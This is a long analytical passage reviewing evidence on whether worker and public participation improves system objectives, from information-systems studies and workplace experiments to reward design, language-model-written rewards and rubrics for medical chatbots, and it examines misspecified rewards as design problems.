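Researchers in information systems, the field that studies how organisations build and use software, compared hundreds of ordinary projects, whereas comparing Örebro with a workshop that kept ISA-KLAR would have covered only two workplaces. They typically asked people how much the users had taken part in a project and how well the system had turned out, then looked for a correlation. A few also ran experiments, some of which came close to separating the content effect from the acceptance effect.

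The "users" in these statistics are a broader group than affected workers. Many were managers or accountants, and some were students standing in for users. Participation ranged from jointly designing the system to commenting on decisions others had already made.

### Pooled studies of user participation

In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, Jun He and William King (2008) combined the results of 82 studies. They concluded that participation was "minimally-to-moderately beneficial" and that it affected users' attitudes and behaviour more than productivity. Attitudes improved about as much as in studies of participation in management generally, but productivity improved less. They suspect that much of the effect on attitudes comes from the emphasis academics and consultants have placed on participation.

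If a project mainly needs people to accept the system, He and King recommend forms of participation that make users feel psychologically involved. If it needs productivity, they recommend participation that gives developers the knowledge of the work that they lack. A hospital that wants its nurses to accept a rota would therefore run different meetings from one that wants to learn from them about late discharges on Fridays.

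In *The effect of user engagement on system success*, Hwang and Thorn (1999) pooled 25 studies and distinguished participation from involvement. Participation is what users do during development, and involvement is how important and personally relevant the system feels to them. Participation had a moderate positive correlation with system quality, use, satisfaction and benefits to the organisation, but almost none with the system's effect on individuals. Involvement generally had larger correlations.

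Reviews differ widely on how often studies find that user involvement helps. Harris and Weistroffer (2009), in *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development*, examined 28 studies published from 1996 onwards and judged that all but one showed a benefit. They cite two earlier reviews, covering 1959 to 1981 and 1982 to 1992, in which only about a third of the studies did. They suggest that systems had become more complex, which made users' knowledge more useful, or that companies had learnt to involve users better. A more mundane explanation is that Harris and Weistroffer accepted whatever measure of success each study used.

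Abelein and Paech (2013), in *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, also found mostly positive correlations. For user satisfaction alone, the studies covered 4,476 respondents, and none found a negative correlation with participation. Bano and Zowghi (2015), in *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*, are more cautious, noting that the results of empirical studies "were not always positive". In an earlier stage of this work, they identified 87 studies from 1980 to 2012. They add in *Users' involvement in requirements engineering and system success* that researchers had paid little attention to which phases of a project benefit most from involvement. The phase matters for objectives because a user who only tests the finished screens has participated without influencing the system's purpose.

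### Who rated the success

Harris and Weistroffer reviewed 28 studies, 17 of which used satisfaction as a measure of success. A satisfaction score can't separate the content effect from the acceptance effect.

The one study that Harris and Weistroffer counted as negative shows that satisfaction with a system can be a poor guide to its quality. Lawrence and colleagues (2002) had 180 students work with forecasting software. When the students could adapt the software to their tastes, they changed only 15.6% of its forecasts, compared with 36.6% when they could not. They evidently trusted the adapted version more, but in about half the cases they had chosen forecasting models that were far from the most accurate. Nurses who had set a scheduler's weights might likewise check its rotas less carefully, although nurses know much more about wards than students know about forecasting.

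The results also depend on who rates the participation. Foster and Franz (1999) questioned 150 users and systems analysts. Users who said they had been more involved were more accepting of the system, but the correlation disappeared when analysts rated the same users' involvement. Users also rated their own involvement higher than the analysts did. Perhaps only the users knew how much influence they had, but liking a system may also lead people to remember having helped with it.

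Some of the measures were very crude. Yetton and colleagues (2000) asked 72 managers one question about participation and one about whether the project was completed as planned, and found a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some other studies asked 31 or 33 questions about participation. Saleem (1996), in *An Empirical Test of the Contingency Approach to User Participation in Information Systems Development*, complained that the usual measures failed to capture how much influence users had on the design, which anyone interested in the specification needs to know.

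Saleem ran a laboratory experiment and a survey, and found that the effect of participation depended on expertise. People who considered themselves experts in the task were unlikely to accept a system unless they had substantially influenced it, while others tended to accept it either way. Harris and Weistroffer list this work as evidence that participation increases acceptance in general. The survey did find a general effect, but the figures they give for the experiment don't show one. Averaged over everyone, participation made no significant difference to system use (*p* = 0.71) or satisfaction (*p* = 0.20).

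Experienced nurses would presumably resist, as Saleem's experts did. They could be resisting out of wounded pride, or because only they can see what is wrong with the rota.

Lynch and Gregor's (2004) study of 38 decision-support systems developed for sale to the agricultural industry gives better evidence of a content effect. It measured success by units sold and market share. Users had influenced the design of all but one of the successful systems, but had little or no involvement in the unsuccessful ones, more than half of which worked reasonably well technically. Most buyers had presumably played no part in the design, so pride in it can't explain their purchases. It seems more likely that the users who did take part made the product more useful to people like themselves. But the study relied on interviews, mainly with managers and developers, who may have remembered users as having more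 influence on successful projects than they did. Companies with more money can also afford more consultation and more advertising.

### Twenty-nine projects where participation went badly

Heinbokel, Sonnentag and colleagues (1996), in *Don't underestimate the problems of user centredness in software development projects*, followed 29 commercial projects in Germany and German-speaking Switzerland. Eight had a user representative on the development team. In eleven others, at least a third of the team dealt with users, and in the remaining ten hardly anybody did. Team members answered questions about the project at the start of the study and again 6 to 12 months later.

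In the first round, participation had no significant relationship with any of the measures. In the second round, projects with more participation had lower ratings for overall success (a correlation of −0.47), team effectiveness (−0.45), flexibility in response to unexpected events (−0.44) and innovation (−0.40). These estimates are imprecise. The ratings of overall success came from only 25 projects, so the true correlation for that measure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.7.

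The interviews suggested reasons. Users developed more sophisticated ideas as the work went on, and asked for changes late, when they were expensive to make. In one project, users wanted a new kind of interface because they had just seen it in another product. In another, a representative demanded changes as the developers were about to start testing. Some users feared that the software would eliminate their jobs or worsen their working conditions, and had no interest in helping. Heinbokel and colleagues think this may have led to misinformation. The same problem can be expected when workers help to specify systems meant to replace them.

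Abelein and Paech classify these results as measures of finishing on time and within budget, and explain them by the resources that participation ties up. But the correlation with time and budget was −0.31 and not significant. The stronger results concerned how well the teams worked and what they achieved.

One possible explanation is reverse causation. A project in trouble might call in users for help, and the users would then look like the cause of the trouble. Heinbokel and colleagues doubt this, because nearly 70% of the user representatives were already there in the early phases. They also found no link between participation and project size. Neither finding rules out that companies put users on the team from the start when they expect a project to be hard to specify.

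Reverse causation can exaggerate the benefits of participation too. A well-run company with time to spare may hold workshops and also write good software. A survey carried out once, after the system is in use, can't show which came first, and most of the studies in these reviews were surveys.

The ratings in the German study came mainly from the people who built the software, and user representatives made up only about a tenth of the sample. A developer who has to redo the interface a week before testing will probably rate the project badly, even if users end up with a better interface. Heinbokel and colleagues acknowledge that their results have no bearing on whether participation makes software more usable or functional, and that there may be a trade-off between that kind of success and the kind they measured. Their finding is strong evidence that participation makes development harder,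 but it doesn't show whether the late changes improved the specification, as some of them probably did.

### The same plan, designed or imposed

Few workplaces would allow the full experiment needed to separate the two effects, but *Impact of Employee Participation in the Development of Pay Incentive Plans* (Lawler and Hackman, 1969) reports the half that isolates the acceptance effect. The participants were a company's part-time employees, who cleaned buildings in the evenings and were often absent. Three work groups each designed a bonus for good attendance, and the company then imposed the same plans on two other groups. Further groups had no bonus. Attendance rose from 88% of scheduled hours to 94% in the groups that had designed their plans, but did not rise significantly in the groups that had the plans imposed on them.

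Since the plans were the same, their content can't explain the difference. Seeborg (1976), in *The Influence of Employee Participation in Job Redesign*, points out that the plans were in no way specific to the groups that made them, so the cleaners don't seem to have used what they knew about their own circumstances. She also notes some evidence that the groups who took part understood their plan better. A bonus can't change workers' behaviour if they don't know how to earn it, so part of what looks like loyalty to their own plan may be a better understanding of it. A company could provide that by explaining the plan, without sharing the decision.

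Scheflen, Lawler and Hackman (1971) returned a year later. Managers had dropped the bonus in two of the three groups that had designed it, and attendance there had fallen below its original level. Attendance stayed high in the group that still had its plan. So the benefit depended on the company keeping the plan the workers had designed. But with only three groups in one condition and two in the other, a single good supervisor could account for much of the difference in attendance.

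Seeborg's own experiment compared plans as well as ways of introducing them. She recruited 25 people from Connecticut businesses and the Yale campus and set up a small factory for two and a half days. Five groups, each with a supervisor, assembled electronic devices. They all worked to the same job descriptions on the first day. Before the second, a consultant explained a theory of motivating work to some of the supervisors and to some of the work groups, and each then redesigned the jobs. The theory came with a formula for how motivating a job is:

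$$\text{MPS} = \frac{\text{variety} + \text{identity} + \text{significance}}{3} \times \text{autonomy} \times \text{feedback}$$

"Identity" here means making a whole, recognisable thing, and "significance" means that the work matters to other people.

The supervisors and the workers started from the same formula as their written objective, and the supervisors followed it more closely. One of the supervisors' designs let each worker build the entire device, and both gave workers some responsibility for training. The workers mostly kept the division into small tasks and concentrated on being able to work together and help each other, which the formula leaves out. Their satisfaction with social relations at work rose significantly more than that of workers in the groups with supervisors' designs.

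Quality may have suffered when workers redesigned their own jobs. Testers rejected 55% of the devices those groups made, compared with 31% of those made under the supervisors' designs. The groups finished so few devices that this proves little, but observers also noticed that people who built whole units took more pride in quality, whoever had designed the job. The workers' designs may have reflected what they wanted more closely but led to worse work. However, the workers were volunteers with one day's experience, so the experiment couldn't test the knowledge that comes from years in a trade.

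Seeborg then had the plant manager impose one work group's design on a fifth group, whose members didn't know where it came from. The table gives the changes in their questionnaire scores from the first day to the second.

| Score | Group that designed the jobs | Group that had the same jobs imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Motivating potential (the formula) | +45.00 | +6.75 |
| Feedback from the job | +0.92 | −0.42 |
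| Sense of responsibility | +0.63 | −1.04 |
| General satisfaction | +0.85 | −0.55 |
| Social satisfaction | +0.83 | −0.67 |

The first two rows are supposed to describe the job, not how people feel about it. The jobs were the same, yet the group that designed them rated them as much more motivating. If participation can change how people describe a job, then the results of many of the statistical studies are doubtful, because they asked participants to rate a system's quality. But each column is a single small group. The group with the imposed design had also received no explanation of the theory and no survey results, so information may again explain some of the difference.

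Experiments on how participation affects output have had mixed results. *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* (Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen, 2017) recounts experiments that former doctoral students of the psychologist Kurt Lewin ran from 1939 to 1946 at Harwood, a textile factory in Virginia. In the most famous one, which Coch and French published in 1948, operators who helped plan changes in their jobs got back to full speed sooner than operators whose managers only told them about the changes. The groups that helped plan the changes also made suggestions about the new jobs, so better methods could explain some of their faster recovery.

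French, Israel and Ås (1960) ran a similar experiment at a footwear factory, reported in *An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory*. The factory was introducing new products, and some groups shared in decisions about the change, such as which group would make what. They produced no more than the groups that didn't share in these decisions. Their attitudes did improve to some extent, mainly among workers who thought it legitimate to have that much influence. The shared decisions had little direct connection with how fast anyone worked, so the experiment suggests that it matters which decisions are shared. It can't show that workers have nothing useful to contribute to a production plan.

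### Experiments that nobody should rely on

The tidiest experiments on software came from the accounting researcher James Hunton. In one, Hunton and Beeler (1997) randomly assigned 516 accounting staff to influence the decisions, to give opinions after the decisions had been made, or to have no say. Late payments to suppliers fell most in the first group, and the second did no better than the third. This experiment would have been valuable because it used an objective measure of performance and compared real influence with the appearance of it.

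According to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015), a Bentley University investigation concluded that Hunton had fabricated data in two papers, and he had 31 retractions by June 2015. Hunton has disputed some of the retractions through a lawyer. Neither paper was about participation, but Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct* lists 25 retracted articles from 1996 to 2013, a period that includes the participation experiments. Those experiments shouldn't count as evidence until somebody else reproduces them.

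Three of the 28 studies in Harris and Weistroffer's review are Hunton's. Without them, 24 of the remaining 25 are positive, so the review's overall count hardly changes. Excluding them does more to weaken the review's most specific recommendation, which is to let users both express opinions and choose from a set of options, because the comparison between those forms of participation comes from Hunton's work.

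### Danish employees and their rotas

The Danish trials of self-rostering are closer to the question of objectives. As in Finland's participatory scheduling, employees enter the shifts they want into software. *Implementation of self-rostering (the PRIO-project)* (Garde and colleagues, 2012) describes the largest trial, in which 28 workplaces either introduced self-rostering or served as a comparison group. The researchers collected questionnaires from 840 employees and records of working hours for 718, at the start and a year later.

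There were three versions. In version A, employees could state when they wanted to start and how long they wanted to work, to the nearest quarter of an hour. In versions B and C, they chose from a list of predefined shifts.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What employees could specify | Start and length, to 15 minutes | Choice of set shifts | Choice of set shifts |
| Working hours | Odds of short shifts and of long shifts each up 4.8 times | No comparable change reported | No comparable change reported |
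| Need for recovery after work | Down 0.17 | Down 0.17 | No effect |
| Physical symptoms | No improvement reported | Down 0.10 | No effect |
| Mental distress | No improvement reported | Down 0.13 | No effect |
| Sleep | No improvement reported | Better | No effect |

The changes in health and recovery are differences in questionnaire scores relative to the comparison group. The published figure for sleep, 1.7, lies outside its confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.30 and is probably a misprint for 0.17.

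Version B did better than version A, which gave employees the most precise control and changed their shifts the most. If the benefits came from better hours, version A should have done best. Garde and colleagues also tested directly whether the changes in working hours accounted for the improvements in health and recovery, and found that they did not. This suggests that employees benefited more from having control over their hours than from the hours they chose.

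This reading may be premature. As with the Swedish schedules, records of hours can't show whether a shift fits round a school run. A content effect of this kind and an acceptance effect would both appear only as better recovery. Versions B and C also gave employees much the same kind of choice but had quite different results, so something about the workplaces or the way they introduced the software must have mattered.

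Overall, the project found no harm to health or recovery, and employees followed most recommendations for acceptable shift work. In Finland, the rise in short sickness absence was largest in the third year of participatory scheduling, so a one-year trial could have missed a similar effect.

A smaller Danish study, *The effect of work-time influence on health and well-being* (Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues, 2011), followed 309 eldercare workers for a year and let employees design the change themselves. Each of the nine work units in the intervention group chose its own way to give staff more influence over their hours. Some units adopted scheduling software, some used questionnaires to collect preferences, and others held discussions. Only the software changed anyone's working hours. Collecting preferences achieved little on its own, presumably because whoever wrote the rota didn't have to use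 them.

Pryce, Albertsen and Nielsen (2006) tested an open rota at a Danish psychiatric hospital. *Factors Influencing Nurses' Work–Life Balance*, a recent systematic review, lists the study as a randomised trial of moderate quality with 177 staff. Nurses on the open rota reported better work–life balance and more job satisfaction than the comparison group, and they were less likely to swap shifts afterwards. The last result is the most useful because it concerns what the nurses did with the rota. Nurses swap shifts that don't suit them, so fewer swaps suggest that the rota fitted better, although nurses may also feel more obliged to work shifts they have chosen themselves.

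### How much credit goes to a better specification

None of these studies shows what share of the benefit of participation comes from content. The experiments that kept the plan the same show that a sizeable benefit can appear without any difference in content, but they involved only a handful of groups. The statistical studies mix the two effects and often measure success by asking the participants. The best signs of a content effect are the sales of the farm software and the drop in swaps among the nurses, but each has another plausible explanation. On this evidence, only a small part of the measured benefit can safely be attributed to a better specification. The true share could be much larger, since hardly anyone designed a study to measure it.

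The Danish employees, like the Finnish ones, chose shifts but did not write an objective. Even under version A, with its quarter-hours, they had no say in how the software would weigh their wishes against each other and against the ward's need for cover. Some models go further and estimate weights from shift workers' choices.

The acceptance effect may also carry over poorly to learned systems. An attendance bonus works only by influencing workers, so its success depends mostly on their understanding and goodwill. A scheduler that minimises a cost formula will produce the same rota whether or not the nurses feel the formula is theirs, though their goodwill still affects whether they follow the rota.

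## Experiments on objectives written by designers, language models, hired experts and the public

The content effect is easier to isolate in learned systems. If researchers train two copies of a system on objectives written by different authors and keep everything else the same, any difference in behavior comes from what the objectives contain. Several groups have made roughly this comparison, using objectives written by designers, language models, experts and members of the public. None included workers with a share in the decision, but the experiments show how good the alternatives to worker participation are.

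### How well designers do

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The rule it learns to follow is called its policy. Until recently, people mostly wrote the reward functions by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well people did this. The 30 participants came from four American research universities and had all studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were undergraduates.

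The task was very simple. A simulated creature moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to keep it from being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

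Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted numbers that failed to encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing, at least when the food and water were far apart. The table compares a correct answer with one participant's.

| State of the creature | A correct reward | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
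| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under the participant's reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though the numbers look sensible as a ranking of how good each state is. A creature that keeps drinking at the water earns 0.3 on most steps, while one that goes to eat will eventually have to walk back hungry and thirsty, losing 1 at every step.

Most participants (83%) judged each state by itself and forgot that the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Involving affected workers would probably not prevent this mistake. Booth and Knox's team cite earlier work in which people with no training in the field made the same mistake, so thirty nurses choosing weights without technical help might well do worse than the students.

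Participants also tended to tune a reward to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test didn't account for which algorithm each participant had chosen, so some participants may have been right to reject the earlier reward. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

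An hour with a toy problem may be an unfair test of designers, but published research had similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. Eight of the research teams explained how they had designed their reward, and all eight had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

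Knox and colleagues then compared two trips that anyone could rank. In one, the car stays parked, and in the other it drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate the rewards of both trips, seven gave the crash a higher reward.

Suppose a reward function gives a point for each per cent of the journey completed and deducts 10 for a collision. A parked car scores 0 and a crash at the halfway point scores 40. Raising the penalty to 150 lowers the crash's score to −100, below that of the parked car. But a completed trip scores 100, so driving would still score higher on average than staying parked if slightly more than half the trips ended safely. None of the nine reward functions required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver, although one was for a racing game.

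Designers have a reason to keep the penalty for crashing low, because a car that is still learning crashes often and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox's team suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves. A passenger could have ranked the two trips but couldn't have suggested this training method.

### Somebody else's preferences

More recent work suggests that designers do better when they have another person's rankings to aim at and can see how close they are. In Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone saw the same 15 pairs of video clips, with a domain expert's preferred landing marked in each pair, and could check which clip their current weights favoured. Six of them also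 saw a single score for how well the weights agreed with the expert. If there are no ties, the score is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that the reward function ranks as the expert did, and *Q* is the number it ranks the other way. A reward function that matches the expert on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6.

Spacecraft trained on the rewards from the group with the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. One group had six people and the other had five, so the true difference could be much smaller. The domain expert was also one of the researchers. The method would still suit a hospital, because nurses wouldn't need to know how rewards add up. They could choose between pairs of draft rotas, and developers could adjust the weights until the formula ranked each pair the same way.

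But Muslimani and colleagues assume that the eight features are enough to describe a good landing, and a rota system's features may leave out something nurses care about. If the score stayed low however the features were weighted, that would at least suggest that something was missing.

Designers can also get help finding situations where a reward fails. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes reward design as a cycle in which a designer writes a reward, eventually meets a case where it produces the wrong behaviour, and revises it. The paper's method looks for such cases in advance. Like inverse reward design, it treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and it proposes the new situation that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unfamiliar situations more quickly.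 Somebody still has to notice that the behaviour is wrong, and a nurse would probably notice more problems in a rota than a programmer would.

### When a language model writes the reward

Language models have since taken over much of this work. Usually, a model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, then proposes several reward functions as short programs. The software trains a policy on each, scores the results and keeps the best. The model then reads the training results and revises the reward, and the process repeats.

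*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs different versions of this loop under the same conditions. In one example, a model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. All eight were valid programs, but the resulting policies ranged from one that never succeeded to one that succeeded 89% of the time. In the main comparison, most methods trained 40 policies for each task, eight in each of five rounds.

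According to the paper's summary of earlier research, rewards found in this way typically score far higher on benchmarks than human-written ones. The paper's own experiments compare automated methods only with each other. A designer who works by trial and error can now automate that process and usually get a higher-scoring reward, so workers have to do better than designers who use these methods.

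The loop doesn't remove the need for someone to say what counts as success, however. In the standard notation, it looks for the reward

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(R))\big]$$

The policy *A*(*R*) results from training on reward *R*, and the score *F* measures how well the policy performs. A language model can write *R*, but *F* comes from whoever built the benchmark, or from another model that evaluates videos of the robot. Workers who want to influence such a system should therefore focus more on the score than on the reward, because the search will discard any reward that doesn't raise *F*.

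Further rounds don't necessarily bring the reward closer to what people had in mind. On a set of ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards drifted slightly away from the benchmark's hand-written ones over five rounds. This may not be bad, since the hand-written rewards have faults too.

### A robot that scratches an itch

Some of BIRD's tasks come from Assistax, a set of simulations in which a robot arm helps a person who needs care, such as by feeding them or brushing their teeth. One policy learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's reference reward, which comes with the simulator. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would have caused severe pain on a real arm.

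The reference reward, on which the policy looked successful, already contains terms for contact force. Its designers had therefore recognised that a patient cares how hard the robot presses, but they apparently gave force too little weight. The same policy scored badly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent human preferences. A hard limit on force would have been safer than any weight.

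To test whether high scores generally meant good behaviour, the BIRD researchers had two people rate 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. On the robot-arm tasks, the ratings of whether the robot had done the job matched the benchmark score fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. On the care tasks, the correlation was only 0.36. That figure is based on 70 clips of five tasks and has a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.76, so the true match could be anything from absent to fairly good.

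The raters were two of the paper's authors. They weren't carers or patients, and they knew what the study was about. They judged only from video and often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient, so they gave the care robots higher marks than the benchmark did. The weak match is therefore partly due to the raters, but it also shows that video is a poor way for a person or a model to supervise a care robot.

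The raters agreed less about whether a robot had done a task naturally (0.54) than about whether it had done the task at all (0.83). Carers and patients might well disagree about what looks natural too.

The next table sorts the faults from these studies by whether a care worker, a patient or another ordinary user could have named them before anyone trained the system. Nobody has tested this, so the answers are only estimates.

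| Fault | Could they have named it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| The robot presses far too hard | Yes, though an engineer would have to turn "too hard" into newtons |
| The video doesn't show whether the tool touches the patient | Probably, if they knew that a video would decide the score |
| The car prefers crashing to staying parked | Yes, if someone asked them to rank the two trips, but not from reading the weights |
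| A simulated humanoid earns its reward for walking by hopping backwards | Unlikely, though anyone would recognise it as wrong on sight |
| The creature earns more by drinking for ever than by eating | Unlikely without knowing how rewards add up |
| The reward works with only one learning algorithm | No |

The first fault is the one that would hurt somebody and the easiest for a patient to name. A conscientious designer could have named it too, because published safety standards for robots already give limits for pressure on the human body, and the BIRD paper cites one. The case for asking carers is stronger for things that no standard covers, such as which patients flinch when a robot approaches from behind. Several of the other faults become obvious only after the system has learned something strange, which again favours showing people examples over asking them for a list.

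### Doctors' rubrics and models' rubrics

A chatbot that gives medical advice needs a different kind of objective, because no sensor can measure whether the advice is good. Developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a second model judge each answer against it. The simplest way to turn the judgements into a reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

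Here *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wⱼ* is the criterion's weight. With weights of 1 for an essential point, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one, an answer that misses only the important point scores 0.65.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly compared rubrics written by different authors. They used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and trained the same small language model several times on about 3,500 of them. In the runs below, the judge gave each answer one overall mark, using a rubric if it had one. They tested the models on 1,000 other conversations.

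| What the judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer but no rubric | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the question alone | 32.0% |
| A rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer to work from | 35.9% |

The doctors' rubrics led to a score 2.8 points higher than the rubrics the model wrote unaided. Giving the model a good answer to work from closed the gap, and Gunjal and colleagues treat the top two results as comparable. They are right not to make much of a 1.1-point difference, because what looks like nearly the same set-up scored 35.9% in one of their comparisons and 37.2% in another. Rubrics written unaided by a different model, GPT-4o, led to a score of 34.2%, only just below the doctors' score, though with slightly more training data. GPT-4o is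 now an old model, so any advantage the doctors had may have shrunk.

The test should have favoured the doctors, because it graded every answer by criteria that doctors had written in the same style. They still didn't do better, which is fairly strong evidence that, on this kind of task, an expert's sample answer can supply most of what an expert's rubric would. But because doctors wrote the grading criteria, the experiment can't show whether doctors' criteria are the right ones. A patient might care more about whether she understood the advice, and if the doctors' rubrics neglected that, the score wouldn't reflect it.

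Experts may be most useful for listing what can go wrong. The models' rubrics included "pitfalls", criteria about errors to avoid, but removing them did not change the score. Gunjal's team suggest that the models wrote poor pitfalls because predicting common or dangerous mistakes takes experience of the work. They didn't test this by having doctors write them. If they are right, the finding fits the Scandinavian projects, where workers were good at noticing problems that the planners had missed.

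Work from 2026 has mostly tried to make models better at writing rubrics without help. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that the rubrics a model writes unaided share little wording with human-written ones and match their meaning only moderately. Training a model on human rubrics made it better at imitating their wording than their meaning. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of model-written rubrics that also have the missing-attribute problem, because they leave out something essential. One checked only whether an answer named the right capital city, so an answer with the right capital and a factual mistake elsewhere got full marks.

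Model-written rubrics seem to be getting closer to expert-written ones. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write several rubrics, choose the one that best distinguishes between answers, add missing criteria and remove shallow ones. Scores from these rubrics agreed with scores from expert-written ones 9% better than scores from the best competing automatic method did. *Rubricon* and *RubricRAG* both use the experts' rubrics as the standard, so neither can show that a model did better than the experts or that the experts left something out.

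### A hundred graded examples

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard tried to make the most of a little expert time. Their system rewords users' questions so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 reworded questions and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria: a reworded question should keep the original meaning, keep names and other key details, be specific, and be well formed. A language model then applied the criteria throughout training.

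The final reward mixed this rubric with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer:

$$R = a R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a) R_{\text{expert}}$$

With the automatic measure alone, the right document appeared in the top three results for 71.94% of test questions, about the same as without any rewording. Adding the rubric raised this to 74.00%. The rubric's weight made little difference, with results between 73.62% and 74.00% at weights of 15%, 30% and 45%. This supports the point that including a missing item matters more than weighting it exactly.

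It is less clear that the experts were responsible for the improvement. Bansal and colleagues didn't test a rubric written by a model alone, and a model could surely have come up with "keep the meaning" and "keep the names". The test questions were also general ones from a public dataset, where knowledge of finance would hardly help. The experiment shows that a rubric can improve on an automatic measure, but not that an expert has to write it. The researchers warn that any blind spot among a few experts will spread to everything the system does.

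### Asking the public

Members of the public know less about most tasks than doctors or investment specialists do, but many choices in an objective are partly moral. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, asked 517 visitors to a music-themed science website to make some of these choices for a model that predicts whether people in the United States have public health insurance. Four questions were about the model itself, such as which ethnic groups' data to train it on and whether it should use race and sex. The researchers built all 16,352 models that the possible answers allowed.

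The most popular combination of answers, which kept everyone's data and used all the features, produced a model close to the best available compromise between accuracy and equal treatment of ethnic groups. The public also did better than many specialists. About half the participants chose to keep all ethnic groups in the data, whereas 38 of the 59 studies in a review of research that used a well-known reoffending dataset had dropped some.

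The second most popular choice of data, however, was to keep only White people's, which Simson and colleagues take as a reason for caution. The outcome also depends on how organisers combine the answers. A vote for the most popular option gives a good model, but picking one participant at random, which would remove any reason to lie, could give a very bad one. Some participants may also have clicked on the first thing that looked familiar, since they had come to the website for a game about AI-generated music, nobody paid them, and the insurance model was hypothetical.

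*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, trained a chatbot on principles drawn from a public vote. Anthropic normally trains its models with a constitution, a set of written principles that a model uses to criticise and compare its own answers. For this experiment, about 1,000 American adults voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a second constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half.

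They then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language, mathematics, and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. This comes close to isolating the content effect, because the bias test scores a model's answers without regard to who wrote its principles. But lower bias is only one thing the participants might have wanted. The researchers didn't ask them which model behaved more as they had intended, and many statements had to be merged and reworded before a model could use them.

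In 2025, OpenAI checked its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, against public opinion. It asked a little over 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to questions on which values differ, then compared their rankings with those the document implied. The rankings mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages of the document and left others as they were. It didn't train models on rival documents, so the exercise can't show whether the public's version would have produced a better chatbot. The broad agreement suggests that a company's staff can predict much of what people want, at least when the company also writes the questions.

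### Experts and voters without a veto

People who cite these experiments in favour of participation should be careful, because nobody in them took part in the sense the Scandinavian unions meant. The investment experts supplied grades and explanations. In the researchers' words, the experts' judgement is "captured once and replayed at scale". The method doesn't bring them back if the system later behaves badly, although the researchers advise rechecking the rubric when circumstances change. The doctors behind HealthBench wrote criteria for answers, but had no say in whether a clinic should replace a telephone line with a chatbot. Some of their colleagues might lose work if it did, and a doctor paid per criterion has no good way to raise that concern.

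The public had even less influence over how anyone would use the systems. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the questions, decided how to combine the answers and kept control of the final documents. The participants also had little at stake as workers, since people who voted on a chatbot's behavior might never use it.

Workers' authority over an objective matters for its quality as well as for democracy. A hired expert can grade a hundred examples for a system honestly but may never see how it fails six months later. An affected worker will see those failures, and with that authority she could have the objective changed. None of the experiments lasted long enough to measure the benefit.

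A rubric also limits what people can ask for. The repair workers at Örebro could demand a halt to the railway's planning system. A rubric for rotas can reward eleven hours' rest or an experienced nurse on every shift, but it can't express the view that the head nurse should keep writing the rota by hand.

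## Studies that turn workers' judgements into an objective

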